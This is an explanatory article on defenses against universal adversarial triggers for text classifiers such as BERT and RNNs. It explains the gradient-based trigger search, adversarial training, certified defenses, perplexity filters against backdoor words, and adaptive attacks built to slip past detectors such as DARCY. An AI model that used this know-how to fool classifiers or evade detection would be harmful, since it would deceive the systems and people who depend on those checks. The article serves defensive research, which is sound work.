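# Defenses against universal text triggers before large language models

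## What universal triggers are and how a defense is judged

A universal trigger is a short, fixed string of words that pushes a text classifier towards one chosen wrong answer when added to almost any input. A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as spam or ordinary mail, positive or negative film reviews, and real or fake news. Most attacks on classifiers look for a small change that fools the classifier on one particular text. A universal trigger is easier to use because, once an attacker has found it, anyone can paste it in front of any text, with no access to the classifier and no technical skill.

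The idea comes from image recognition, where Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found a single, nearly invisible pattern that made leading neural networks misclassify natural images with high probability. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied it to language in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. In their best-known example, putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of every positive film review cuts a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, though no human reader would take this gibberish for criticism. Putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative reviews cuts accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers do more harm. One word lowers accuracy on positive reviews to 46%, and ten words lower it to 13%. In natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence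 follows from another, one-word triggers cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where it does.

Wallace and colleagues obtained their sentiment figures with all obviously positive or negative words barred from the trigger, which matters when comparing papers. They barred these words because a classifier that calls a review positive after someone adds "amazing" to it has hardly made a mistake. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reran the search with such words allowed and found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. In the same set-up, sampling words at random and keeping the most damaging ones cut accuracy nearly as far, to 11.3%. Much of the extra damage therefore comes from what the words mean, and rather little from the search.

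Nonsensical triggers work partly because of associations between words and labels in the training data. Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in their inference data by how strongly each was associated with each label, and most of their triggers ranked near the top for the label they produced. "Nobody" ranked first, and it made a model label 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first as contradictions. Models trained on the same data learn the same associations, so a trigger found on one often works on another. Keeping a model's internals secret is therefore weak protection.

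The attack also works on longer texts. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) trained a fake-news detector to 75% accuracy, then found a three-token phrase that cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake when added to the end of any article. (A token is a word, a piece of a word or a character that a model processes as one unit.) Volunteers rated articles with the phrase almost as readable as those without it.

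### The trigger search

To find a trigger, the attacker needs the internals of the target model, or of a similar model that stands in for it. The attacker picks the target class, meaning the label the classifier should wrongly give, and a length, say three words. The starting trigger is neutral: "the the the". The attacker puts it in front of a batch of texts from other classes and computes the loss, a number that shrinks as the model gives the target class a higher probability. The goal is the trigger with the smallest average loss:

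$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \right]$$

Here $t_{adv}$ is the trigger, $t$ an ordinary text from the collection $\mathcal{T}$, $f$ the classifier, $\tilde{y}$ the target class and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The semicolon joins trigger and text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts. Averaging makes the trigger universal, since a phrase that fools the model on only one review barely changes the average.

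The obvious way to improve "the the the" is to try every word in every position. With a vocabulary of 19,000 words and three positions, that means 57,000 runs of the model over the batch for a single round. The shortcut comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who used it to swap single characters. A neural network represents each token as a vector, its embedding, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradient: the direction in which a small shift of that vector would raise the loss fastest. From the gradient the attacker can estimate the effect of any swap without running the model again. Wallace and colleagues score a candidate word for position $i$ as

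$$\left[ e' - e_{adv_i} \right]^{\top} \nabla_{e_{adv_i}} \mathcal{L}$$

where $e_{adv_i}$ is the embedding of the word now in that position, $e'$ the embedding of the candidate, and $\nabla_{e_{adv_i}} \mathcal{L}$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding, averaged over the batch. The score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change. The most negative score marks the most promising swap, and scoring the entire vocabulary costs less than one ordinary run of the model.

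The estimate treats the loss as linear, which holds for small shifts, but replacing a word is a large one. The search therefore uses the scores only to draw up a shortlist. For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues took the 20 best-scoring words for a position, ran the model with each, kept the one with the lowest actual loss and moved on to the next position. This takes 60 runs per round instead of 57,000. The rounds repeat on fresh batches until the trigger stops changing. A beam search extends this method by keeping several partial triggers, in case a word that looks second-best early on leads to a better phrase. For classifiers, the beam search helped little or not at all, while testing a longer shortlist helped a great deal.

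### What a defender can work with

The attack's main strength is that one phrase works on all inputs, but this is also a weakness. The same few tokens appear in every attacked text, and a defender can run the attacker's search on their own model to learn in advance what the attacker is likely to find.

The search also tends to end in the same places. Le and colleagues started it from random words many times and found that it usually converged to a small set of triggers. These are strong optima, phrases that no single swap improves much. This evidence is limited because Le and colleagues used models they had modified to attract the search, and they left open whether the result holds for other models and data. Wallace and colleagues, working with ordinary models, reported that restarts ended at a similar loss, and they took this to mean that several effective triggers exist. Both findings fit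 a picture of a few strong optima, in which a defender who blocks the strongest has not blocked the rest.

A defender can counter triggers in three ways. The first is to train the model on attacked texts with their correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. The second is to check incoming text, either with a filter that removes suspicious words, such as those that raise the text's perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model), or with a detector that flags the whole input. The third is to influence which triggers the attacker's search finds, by training the model to be vulnerable to chosen words and then watching for them. Le and colleagues' defense, DARCY, plants such decoys, called trapdoors.

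### Test sets and classifiers

Four collections of short English texts recur in the experiments. The sizes below are those of Le and colleagues.

| Test set | Content | Classes | Texts | Words per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (Movie Reviews) | film-review sentences | positive, negative | 11,000 | 21 |
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | sentences and phrases from film reviews | positive, negative | 101,000 | 19 |
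| SJ (Subjectivity) | sentences about films | subjective, objective | 10,000 | 24 |
| AG News | news items | world, sports, business, science and technology | 120,000 | 38 |

The texts are short enough that a three-word trigger makes up about an eighth of an attacked film review.

The classifiers are of three types. A convolutional network (CNN) scans a text in small windows, two to four words wide in Le and colleagues' version, and keeps only the strongest response to each pattern, so a few odd words can outweigh the rest. A recurrent network (RNN) reads one word at a time and updates a running summary. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" worked against a model of this type. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the CNN and RNN each have about six million parameters. The third type is the transformer. BERT, with 109 million parameters, is a transformer that Google trained on a large body of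 general text before it was tuned for particular tasks, and RoBERTa is a variant of BERT that was trained longer and with better-tuned settings.

### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it classifies correctly when the trigger is present. A defense has to keep both high, since a model that resists triggers but misclassifies ordinary reviews is useless. The attack success rate is the share of previously correct predictions that the trigger flips. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%, which gives a success rate of about 66%, assuming that it corrected none of the model's earlier mistakes.

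Detectors need two measures of their own. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. False positives matter because the classifier typically refuses to label a flagged input, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes. Both rates are needed, since a detector that flags everything has a TPR of 100% but also an FPR of 100%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a rule that calls every creature with a large red nose a clown, which identifies all the clowns but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

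Most detectors produce a score, and the defender chooses the threshold above which a text counts as attacked. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUC, measures how well the scores separate attacked from ordinary inputs, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. TPR and FPR are a better guide than the AUC, which can make a detector look better than it is. For example, a detector that answers only yes or no, never raises a false alarm and misses half of all attacks has an AUC of 75%. This matters for DARCY, whose AUC in Le and colleagues' tables is, up to rounding, the average of its TPR and the share of ordinary texts it lets through.

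Even a good pair of rates can disappoint in use, because attacks are rare. Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 texts, of which 1,000 carry a trigger, and runs a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 2%. The detector flags 990 of the attacked texts. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 ordinary ones, which is 19,980. Of 20,970 alarms in all, fewer than 5% are real. In general, if $p$ is the share of texts that carry a trigger,

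$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Even with a TPR of 100%, the share of real alarms stays below 5%. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR has to fall to about 0.1%. Axelsson made this argument about break-ins to computer systems. He assumed far rarer attacks and concluded that a useful detector could raise only about one false alarm in 100,000 events. He worried that people who see mostly false alarms stop looking at any of them. Triggers spread easily, though, so the base rate can jump. If a tenth of the texts carried one, the same detector's alarms would be right 85% of the time.

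### Unchanged and adapted attacks

All these numbers depend on which attack the defender tests against. An unchanged attack is the standard trigger search, run as if no defense existed. An adapted attack is a search altered to get round a particular defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets the standard, which is an attack designed after the defense is complete, by someone who knows how the defense works and is limited only by the agreed rules of the attack.

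A defense can catch nearly all unchanged attacks and still fail against attacks designed to evade it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors for attacks on image classifiers. One detector, a network trained to distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones, caught 98% of unchanged attacks on pictures of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner then changed the attack's objective so that an image counted as a success only if the classifier mislabeled it and the detector missed it. The new attack succeeded every time, and its images needed only about 10% more distortion than those from the unchanged attack.

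That attack required detector access, the ability to run the defender's detector while searching. An attacker without access can still adapt. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute detector in the same way on similar data, attacked it, and tested whether the result also fooled the real one. Keeping a detector secret may protect it, but only if attackers need access to evade it. For text, *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger search that runs the detector on each candidate and keeps those it scores like ordinary text.

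Testing against an adapted attack is not enough either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defenses they took from leading machine-learning conferences, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already tried adapted attacks. Often the inventors had reused an attack built for an earlier defense without refitting it. A failed adapted attack is therefore only modest evidence for a defense, since a few weeks' work may produce a better attack, while a successful one is much stronger evidence against it.

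The simplest way to adapt a trigger attack to a defense is the rank-skipping search, which ignores the best $P$ candidate words at each step and chooses among the rest. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the defense, only to suspect that the top-ranked words are bait or already on a defender's list. Le and colleagues devised this search to test DARCY. They mostly set $P$ to 20 and considered at most 40 candidates per step. Words ranked 21st to 40th are still in the top quarter of one percent of a 19,000-word vocabulary. It is less clear how much harm they do, because Le and colleagues' tables for this attack report how often each detector caught the triggers but not the accuracy under attack. The triggers that escaped detection may also have been weaker.

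## Adversarial training on triggers and on perturbed word vectors

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Defenders have tried this against universal triggers in two ways. One is to find triggers, insert them into training texts and retrain the model. This trains the model on the same kind of input an attacker would use, but only on the triggers the defender has found. The other is to leave the words unchanged and shift their embeddings slightly in whatever direction does the most harm. This covers small changes in every direction to words already in the text, but not larger changes or added words.

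### Inoculation

Retraining on triggers grew out of a method for diagnosing models. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, asked why models that do well on an ordinary test set do badly on "challenge" sets, which researchers design to make them fail. They continued training a model on a few challenge examples, then measured its accuracy on both sets again. If the model now does well on both sets, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If nothing changes, the weakness lies in the model. If accuracy on the ordinary set falls, the model may have adapted to some quirk of the challenge set.

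Two of Liu and colleagues' challenge sets amount to handwritten universal triggers. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). One set adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, and the other adds "and true is true". Neither phrase changes what the hypothesis claims, but the first contains a negation, which models associate with contradiction. In *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* (2023), a small transformer recognized only 7% of entailment pairs when that phrase was added. But a model can learn to disregard a known phrase from few examples. Training one of Liu and colleagues' models on 100 examples from either set, equal to less than 0.03% of its original training data, closed over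 90% of the gap between its scores on ordinary pairs and on that set, and the model stayed accurate on ordinary pairs.

Adversarial training worked less well for reading comprehension. In the challenge set Adversarial SQuAD, every paragraph ends with a distracting sentence that resembles the question. Training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap between one model's scores on ordinary and adversarial paragraphs, but its score on ordinary paragraphs fell by 7%. Liu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a rule about position, because the distractor always comes last and earlier work had shown that models trained on this set ignore the final sentence. A classifier trained on texts with triggers at the front could learn a similar rule, and an attacker could then evade it by putting the trigger somewhere else.

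Liu and colleagues also warn that if nearly all examples in a challenge set have the same label, the model just learns to predict that label. Adding triggers only to the class under attack can cause the same problem. If a trigger appears only in front of negative reviews, the model can learn to treat it as a sign of a negative review.

Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, inoculated a model against triggers found by search. They searched for one-word triggers on an older inference model and tried them on ELECTRA-small, a compact relative of BERT, so the attack relied on triggers transferring between models. They then trained ELECTRA further, for one pass over 6,000 pairs, half of them with a trigger in front of the hypothesis. The table shows its accuracy for each true label.

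| True label | Clean, before | With trigger, before | Clean, after | With trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 25.8% | 88.9% | 90.1% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 25.8% | 84.8% | 87.5% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 83.6% | 91.2% | 92.0% |

ELECTRA recovered completely but lost one or two points of clean accuracy on entailment and neutral pairs. However, the test triggers came from the same search as those in the retraining data, and Verma and Agarwal report no new search against the retrained model. The experiment shows that retraining protected ELECTRA against known triggers, but it didn't test the model against new ones.

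After retraining, the model did slightly better with a trigger than without one in all three classes. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they could also mean that the model had learned to use the triggers as hints about the label. Verma and Agarwal chose triggers by class, such as "nobody" for entailment pairs and "cats" for neutral ones. If "nobody" mostly appeared in front of entailment pairs during retraining, the model could have learned to link it with entailment. They describe the distribution of triggers in the retraining data as uniform, which would rule this out if "uniform" means that each trigger appeared equally often with each label.

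### Searching again after every round

A defender who retrains once leaves the attacker free to search again. The obvious remedy is to keep alternating, with a new search after each round of training. Ideally, this would solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(t,y)} \left[ \mathcal{L}(y, f_\theta(t_{adv}; t)) \right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the true label of text $t$. The inner part is the attacker's problem, to find the one trigger that does the most harm on average. The outer part is the defender's, to choose parameters that keep even this harm small. In practice, neither side finds its best move. The trigger search tests only a shortlist of words, and the defender trains on the triggers found so far.

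Arockiaraj and colleagues built such a loop for film reviews from SST. In each round, they searched for triggers that would make the current model classify negative reviews as positive, and added them to a stock. They then put triggers from the stock in front of training reviews, kept the labels, and trained for up to five more passes. The parameter $\beta$ is the share of training reviews that receive a trigger, and $\alpha$ is 1 if the original reviews also stay in the training data and 0 if the model trains only on the altered set. Running 100 rounds took about two hours.

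| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.6$ | 78.7% | 32.9% |
| $\alpha=1$, $\beta=1$ | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| $\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$ | 83.9% | 48.8% |

In the best case, the attack success rate fell from about 96% to about 42%. This is a large improvement, but the trigger still flipped two in five of the reviews that the model otherwise got right. (The abstract gives the starting accuracy as 12% instead of 3%. The higher figure matches a different experiment, in which the search had to produce fluent phrases.)

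The significance of the 48.8% depends on whether the final model faced a new trigger or one it had trained on. The trigger was probably new, though Arockiaraj and colleagues do not say so outright. They describe the attacked test set as the product of the standard trigger search, and their accuracy curves jump up and down from round to round. Against a fixed trigger, the model would probably have recovered within a few rounds, as ELECTRA did after a single pass. Instead it improved slowly, and after 20 rounds its accuracy under attack was still only 11% to 23%, depending on the settings.

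Even so, Arockiaraj and colleagues left the attack unchanged. They did not try longer triggers, a longer shortlist or a different position in the text. Position may matter most for the best-scoring model, because every review in its retraining data began with a trigger. The model could have learned to give little weight to the first three words, whatever they were.

Arockiaraj and colleagues measured accuracy only on the class under attack, here the 428 negative reviews in the development set. A model that had drifted towards calling everything negative would score higher in both columns of the table. They do not report the retrained models' accuracy on positive reviews, which would reveal such a drift. Clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.9%, a difference of six reviews.

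The results also don't show why one setting beat another. In Arockiaraj and colleagues' 20-round trials with five passes per round, accuracy under attack was 21%, 23%, 16% and 17% for $\beta$ of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which doesn't support their view that a higher $\beta$ helped. They were surprised that dropping the original reviews worked best, and suggested that triggers make the training data more varied. They also concluded that the weakness had come from the data, not the model. Liu and colleagues make that diagnosis when a model recovers on both sets, but this model recovered only partially, with the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack shrinking from 79 points to 35.

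The correct label for a text with a trigger is sometimes in doubt. Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed sentiment words in triggers, which Wallace and colleagues had barred, and against an undefended model their search found "vividly thought-provoking captivating". A reader who saw those words before a lukewarm review might reasonably hesitate to call the whole text negative. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be defensible answers, and a model that learns to ignore such words may also learn to ignore real praise. The problem is worse in fact checking. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) points out that triggers often invert the meaning of a claim and so change its correct label. Retraining on such claims with the old labels teaches the model mistakes. The paper proposes searching for triggers that leave the label intact. These still lowered a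 fact checker's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 23.1 points, and they could supply safer training data.

The loop is promising, but the evidence comes from a small study of one dataset. Arockiaraj and colleagues do not name their classifier, but they built on Wallace and colleagues' code, whose sentiment model is a recurrent network, so theirs is probably the same older type of model.

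A test on a larger model produced a much smaller gain. In *CR-UTP*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied adversarial training to RoBERTa-large on SST reviews. The attack was TrojLLM, which finds universal triggers by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) instead of gradients. Training against it lowered the attack success rate only from 91.9% to 80.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.9%. The training did almost nothing against TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms separately for each text. That attack's success rate fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. They used 16 training examples per class, which may explain part of the difference from the SST loop.

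### Why new triggers keep turning up

Results on natural language inference show that a defender may have to deal with many triggers. Wallace and colleagues listed five words that each reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to nearly zero: "nobody", "never", "sad", "scared" and "championship". Peng and colleagues, using a different search on the same type of model, found "tall", "spacecraft", "aunts", "crying" and "helpless", each of which reduced accuracy to below 5%. Arockiaraj and colleagues sampled words at random and found two more, "sisters" and "zombie", which reduced accuracy to 0.6% and 0.2%.

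An attacker may not need to search for triggers, because words that happen to correlate with a label in the training data already work as triggers. Wallace and colleagues took the words most strongly correlated with contradiction and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. "No", "tv" and "naked" cut another model's accuracy to between 1% and 4%. Retraining on "nobody" removes one such correlation but may leave hundreds of others.

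Whether this defeats the defense depends on what the model learns from retraining. If it learns only that "nobody" is uninformative, the attacker can use "aunts" instead. But retraining on a few known triggers could protect against all the others if the model learns to ignore any stray word in front of a hypothesis. A direct test would retrain on some triggers and measure accuracy on the rest. The SST loop offers indirect evidence that the learning is narrow. After 20 rounds the model had seen many triggers, yet a new search still lowered its accuracy to 23% or less. Accuracy kept rising over the next 80 rounds, though, so some of the learning probably carried over to new triggers.

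### Shifting the word vectors

The second kind of adversarial training avoids the need to find triggers. Suppose that $X$ is the matrix of a text's embeddings, with one row per word, and $\delta$ is a matrix of the same shape that holds a small shift for each of them. Training then aims at

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(X+\delta), y) \right]$$

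The inner maximization finds the most harmful shift whose overall size is within the radius $\epsilon$, and the outer minimization adjusts the model to withstand it. The maximum is now inside the average, so each text gets its own worst shift, whereas the earlier formula used a single trigger for all texts.

Three methods solve this problem approximately. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a small shift and improves it over several steps:

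$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \left( \delta_k + \eta \, \frac{g(\delta_k)}{\|g(\delta_k)\|} \right)$$

Each step follows $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, with step size $\eta$. If the result lies outside the radius, the projection $\Pi$ brings it back to the edge. Every step takes a full forward and backward pass through the network, and *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) estimates that this makes training about ten times slower.

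FreeAT reduces computation by getting two gradients from each backward pass. The pass that gives the gradient for the shift also gives the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation, so FreeAT updates both the shift and the parameters at every step. However, each new shift suits the model as it was one update earlier. FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, also collects the parameter gradients at every step, but updates the model only once, after the last step, using their average. In effect, the model trains on several differently shifted copies of each batch.

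Zhu and colleagues were interested in accuracy on ordinary text, not in security. FreeLB raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. By contrast, adversarial training can lower an image classifier's clean accuracy by 10 to 15 points. Because the method reduces clean accuracy little or not at all on text, the main question is whether it stops triggers.

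Zhu and colleagues call their embedding attack strictly stronger than one that has to use real words, because it can move a vector to a point where no word lies. That is true only of changes that fit within the attack's radius, and adding a trigger does not. A 21-word review has 21 rows in $X$, and with a three-word trigger it has 24, so no shift of the original rows can produce it. Padding all texts to the same length doesn't solve this, because the trigger pushes every word three places along, and nearly every row then holds a different word's vector. Even if three neutral words already stood at the front, turning "the the the" into "zoning tapping fiennes" would mean moving three vectors all the way to those of other words. Zhu and colleagues keep the radius small so that the text keeps its meaning, whereas a trigger search can choose from the whole vocabulary.

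Training on shifted word vectors matches the attack by Gao and Oates described in *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), which causes misclassification by adding a single small vector to every embedding in a text. An attacker who can only submit words can't do this. The training could still help against triggers indirectly, because a model whose output changes little under small shifts may also react less sharply to odd words.

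In image recognition, universal perturbations and training perturbations are both small changes to pixels, which a defender can add to any image of the right size. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi et al., 2018) and shared adversarial training (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2019) therefore train against one perturbation for many images at once. The closest equivalent for text is the attack-and-retrain loop, where the defender has to search through words instead of following a gradient smoothly.

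### A test of PGD, FreeAT and FreeLB

Peng and colleagues tested all three methods against universal triggers generated by IndisUAT, a search method designed to evade DARCY's detector. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Test set | Classifier | No defense | PGD | FreeAT | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SJ | RNN | 7.7% | 61.5% | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| SJ | CNN | 12.1% | 35.7% | 48.0% | 29.5% |
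| SJ | BERT | 48.8% | 43.8% | 42.7% | 44.1% |
| AG News | RNN | 52.6% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| AG News | CNN | 26.2% | 59.6% | 54.2% | 42.5% |
| AG News | BERT | 32.9% | 44.6% | 58.5% | 19.4% |

The recurrent network benefited most. On AG News, the attack lowered its accuracy by only 7 to 9 points after adversarial training, compared with 33 before. The CNN also improved, though it still misclassified more than half of the attacked texts on SJ. The results for BERT were poor. All three methods left it slightly worse off on SJ, and FreeLB lowered its accuracy on AG News to 19.4%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four classes. Accuracy on clean text held up in almost every case, as it had for Zhu and colleagues.

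These figures may overstate the protection, for two reasons. First, Peng and colleagues do not say whether they searched for new triggers against each hardened model. If they reused triggers from the undefended models, the table shows only that old triggers work less well on the new models, and new ones might do much more damage. Second, IndisUAT rules out triggers that a detector would flag, though these models have no such detector. A search without this restriction might find stronger triggers.

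The accuracies without a defense are uncertain too. For the recurrent network on both test sets and the CNN on SJ, they are 7.7%, 52.6% and 12.1%, the same figures that Peng and colleagues report elsewhere for models protected by DARCY. They may have used the DARCY models as the baseline. DARCY's trapdoors weaken a model, so an ordinary one might have done better under attack, which would make the gain from adversarial training smaller. Peng and colleagues also don't give the radius, so the strength of the training is unclear. The table is reasonable evidence that shifting word vectors fails to protect BERT, and weaker evidence that it protects the older networks.

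### Certificates against inserted words

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The usual method for obtaining one is randomized smoothing, in which the defender classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no change within the limit can overturn it. Because the defender estimates the margin from a sample, the guarantee holds with a set probability, typically 99.9%.

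Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, developed a certificate that covers inserted words. Their classifier works with texts of fixed length, so inserted words push out the last ones, which are often just padding. Zhang and colleagues treat this as two changes at once: some vectors change, and the order changes. To guard against both, they shuffle each copy completely and add random Gaussian noise to all its vectors. With a complete shuffle, it should make no difference where the attacker inserts the words. What remains is a limit on how far the new vectors may lie from the ones they replace:

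$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2} \left( \Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B}) \right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\underline{p_A}$ a lower bound on the share of copies classified as the winning class, $\overline{p_B}$ an upper bound on the share for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the winning class gets at least 99% of the copies and the runner-up at most 1%, noise of strength 1 gives a radius of about 2.3. More noise extends the radius but also makes the copies harder to classify.

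BERT classified 93.6% of AG News texts correctly and with a certificate under weak noise, and 91.2% under strong noise. For a recurrent network on long film reviews, the figures were 82.2% and 71.4%. These percentages include certificates of any radius. As the required radius grows, the share of certified texts falls, and beyond a certain point it drops abruptly to zero. Because the radius limits the distance between vectors rather than the number of changed words, even one word can exceed it if its vector lies far enough from that of the word it replaces. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on attacks that insert synonyms or words that suit the context. On texts that had fooled the undefended models, it gave the right answer with a certificate 79% and 77% of the time. They did not test universal triggers, whose words need not resemble anything in the text.

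A limit on the number of changed words would suit triggers better. *CERT-ED* (2024) describes a certificate of this kind. The method deletes words at random from each copy of the input, and the certificate covers any change up to a certain edit distance, which is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced. Inserting a three-word trigger gives an edit distance of three, regardless of which words it contains or where they appear.

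The difficulty is that removing a trigger at random takes most of the text with it. Lou and colleagues explain this for a related method that blanks out words instead of deleting them. In the worst case, a single visible trigger word is enough to fool the model, so more than half of the copies must hide the entire trigger. If each word has a probability $p$ of being blank and the trigger has $r$ words, this requires

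$$p^r > 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.5^{1/r}$$

$p$ has to exceed 50% for one word, 71% for two and 79% for three. At 79%, a 21-word film review keeps about four words, often too few to tell praise from criticism.

Lou and colleagues tried to make RoBERTa-large handle missing words better. They selected prompts that worked well on heavily blanked texts and combined the model's answers to five of them. They then ran Wallace and colleagues' attack on SST reviews with 70% of the words blank. Blanking alone cut the attack success rate from 96.9% to 79.9%, and adding the selected prompts cut it to 50.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 85.5% with the selected prompts and to 80.8% without them. Blanking 70% of the words is slightly too little for a guarantee against triggers of more than one word, because it hides both words of a two-word trigger in only 49% of the blanked copies.

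## Filtering out words that a language model finds unlikely

Random blanking has to hide most of a text to be reasonably sure of hiding the trigger. A filter that could identify the words that do not belong would need to delete only a few. This looked easy with the first universal triggers. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, counted how often words occur in the training reviews of SST. The words of the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average count of 14, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. Deleting all rare words would stop this trigger, but it would also remove names and unusual adjectives, and an attacker could evade this filter by searching for triggers only among common words. A better test is whether a word fits the text around it, which a language model can estimate.

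### Deleting one word at a time

A language model such as GPT-2 gives each word a probability based on the words before it. The perplexity of a text $x$ with $n$ words averages these probabilities:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means that predicting the next word was, on average, as hard as guessing among 50 equally likely words.

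The outlier-word filter comes from Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, who designed it against backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training so that a secret word such as "cf" later produces an answer of the attacker's choice. Universal triggers need no tampering, but both attacks insert words that have nothing to do with the surrounding text. The filter first computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text. It then leaves out each word in turn, computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains, and gives the word a suspicion score:

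$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A high score means that the text reads better without the word. The filter deletes every word that scores above a threshold $t_s$ and passes the rest to the classifier. Qi and colleagues use ordinary texts to find the lowest threshold that doesn't hurt accuracy. A defender who has no such texts can set the threshold to zero.

One attacked review reads "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again", where "tq" is the trigger. Leaving out "tq" lowers the perplexity by 211, so the filter deletes it. Leaving out "Jagger" lowers it by 86, so the filter deletes the name too, which does no harm here. But the scores of triggers and ordinary words overlap. In the unattacked sentence "The movie exists for its soccer action and its fine acting", leaving out "soccer" lowers the perplexity by 86.90. In another review, leaving out the trigger "mb" lowers it by 86.88, so any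 threshold that deletes "mb" would also delete "soccer".

A little algebra shows which words are at risk. Let $s_i$ be the surprise of word $i$, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability, and $S$ the total surprise of the text. Let $h_i$ be the help that the word gives to later words: the amount by which their surprise would grow without it. Then

$$\log p_0 - \log p_i = \frac{1}{n-1} \left( s_i - h_i - \frac{S}{n} \right)$$

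With a threshold of zero, the filter therefore deletes every word whose surprise, minus how much it helps predict later words, exceeds the average surprise of the text. A stray "tq" has a high $s_i$ and a negative $h_i$, because it makes the next word harder to predict. A word inside a coherent phrase has a high $h_i$, because the rest of the phrase is harder to predict without it, so the filter tends to keep it. The factor in front makes long texts harder to filter, because the same odd word changes the perplexity only about a tenth as much in a text ten times as long.

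### How well it removes backdoor triggers

Qi and colleagues tested the filter on BERT and a recurrent network, using three datasets. It lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. In their most detailed analysis, of BERT on SST reviews with a single rare word as the trigger, the filter deleted the trigger from about three quarters of the attacked reviews. The attack succeeded on all the reviews that kept the trigger and 18% of the reviews that lost it.

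The threshold made a large difference. With the tuned threshold, the success rate of this attack fell from 100% to 40%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. With a threshold of zero, the success rate fell to 16%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

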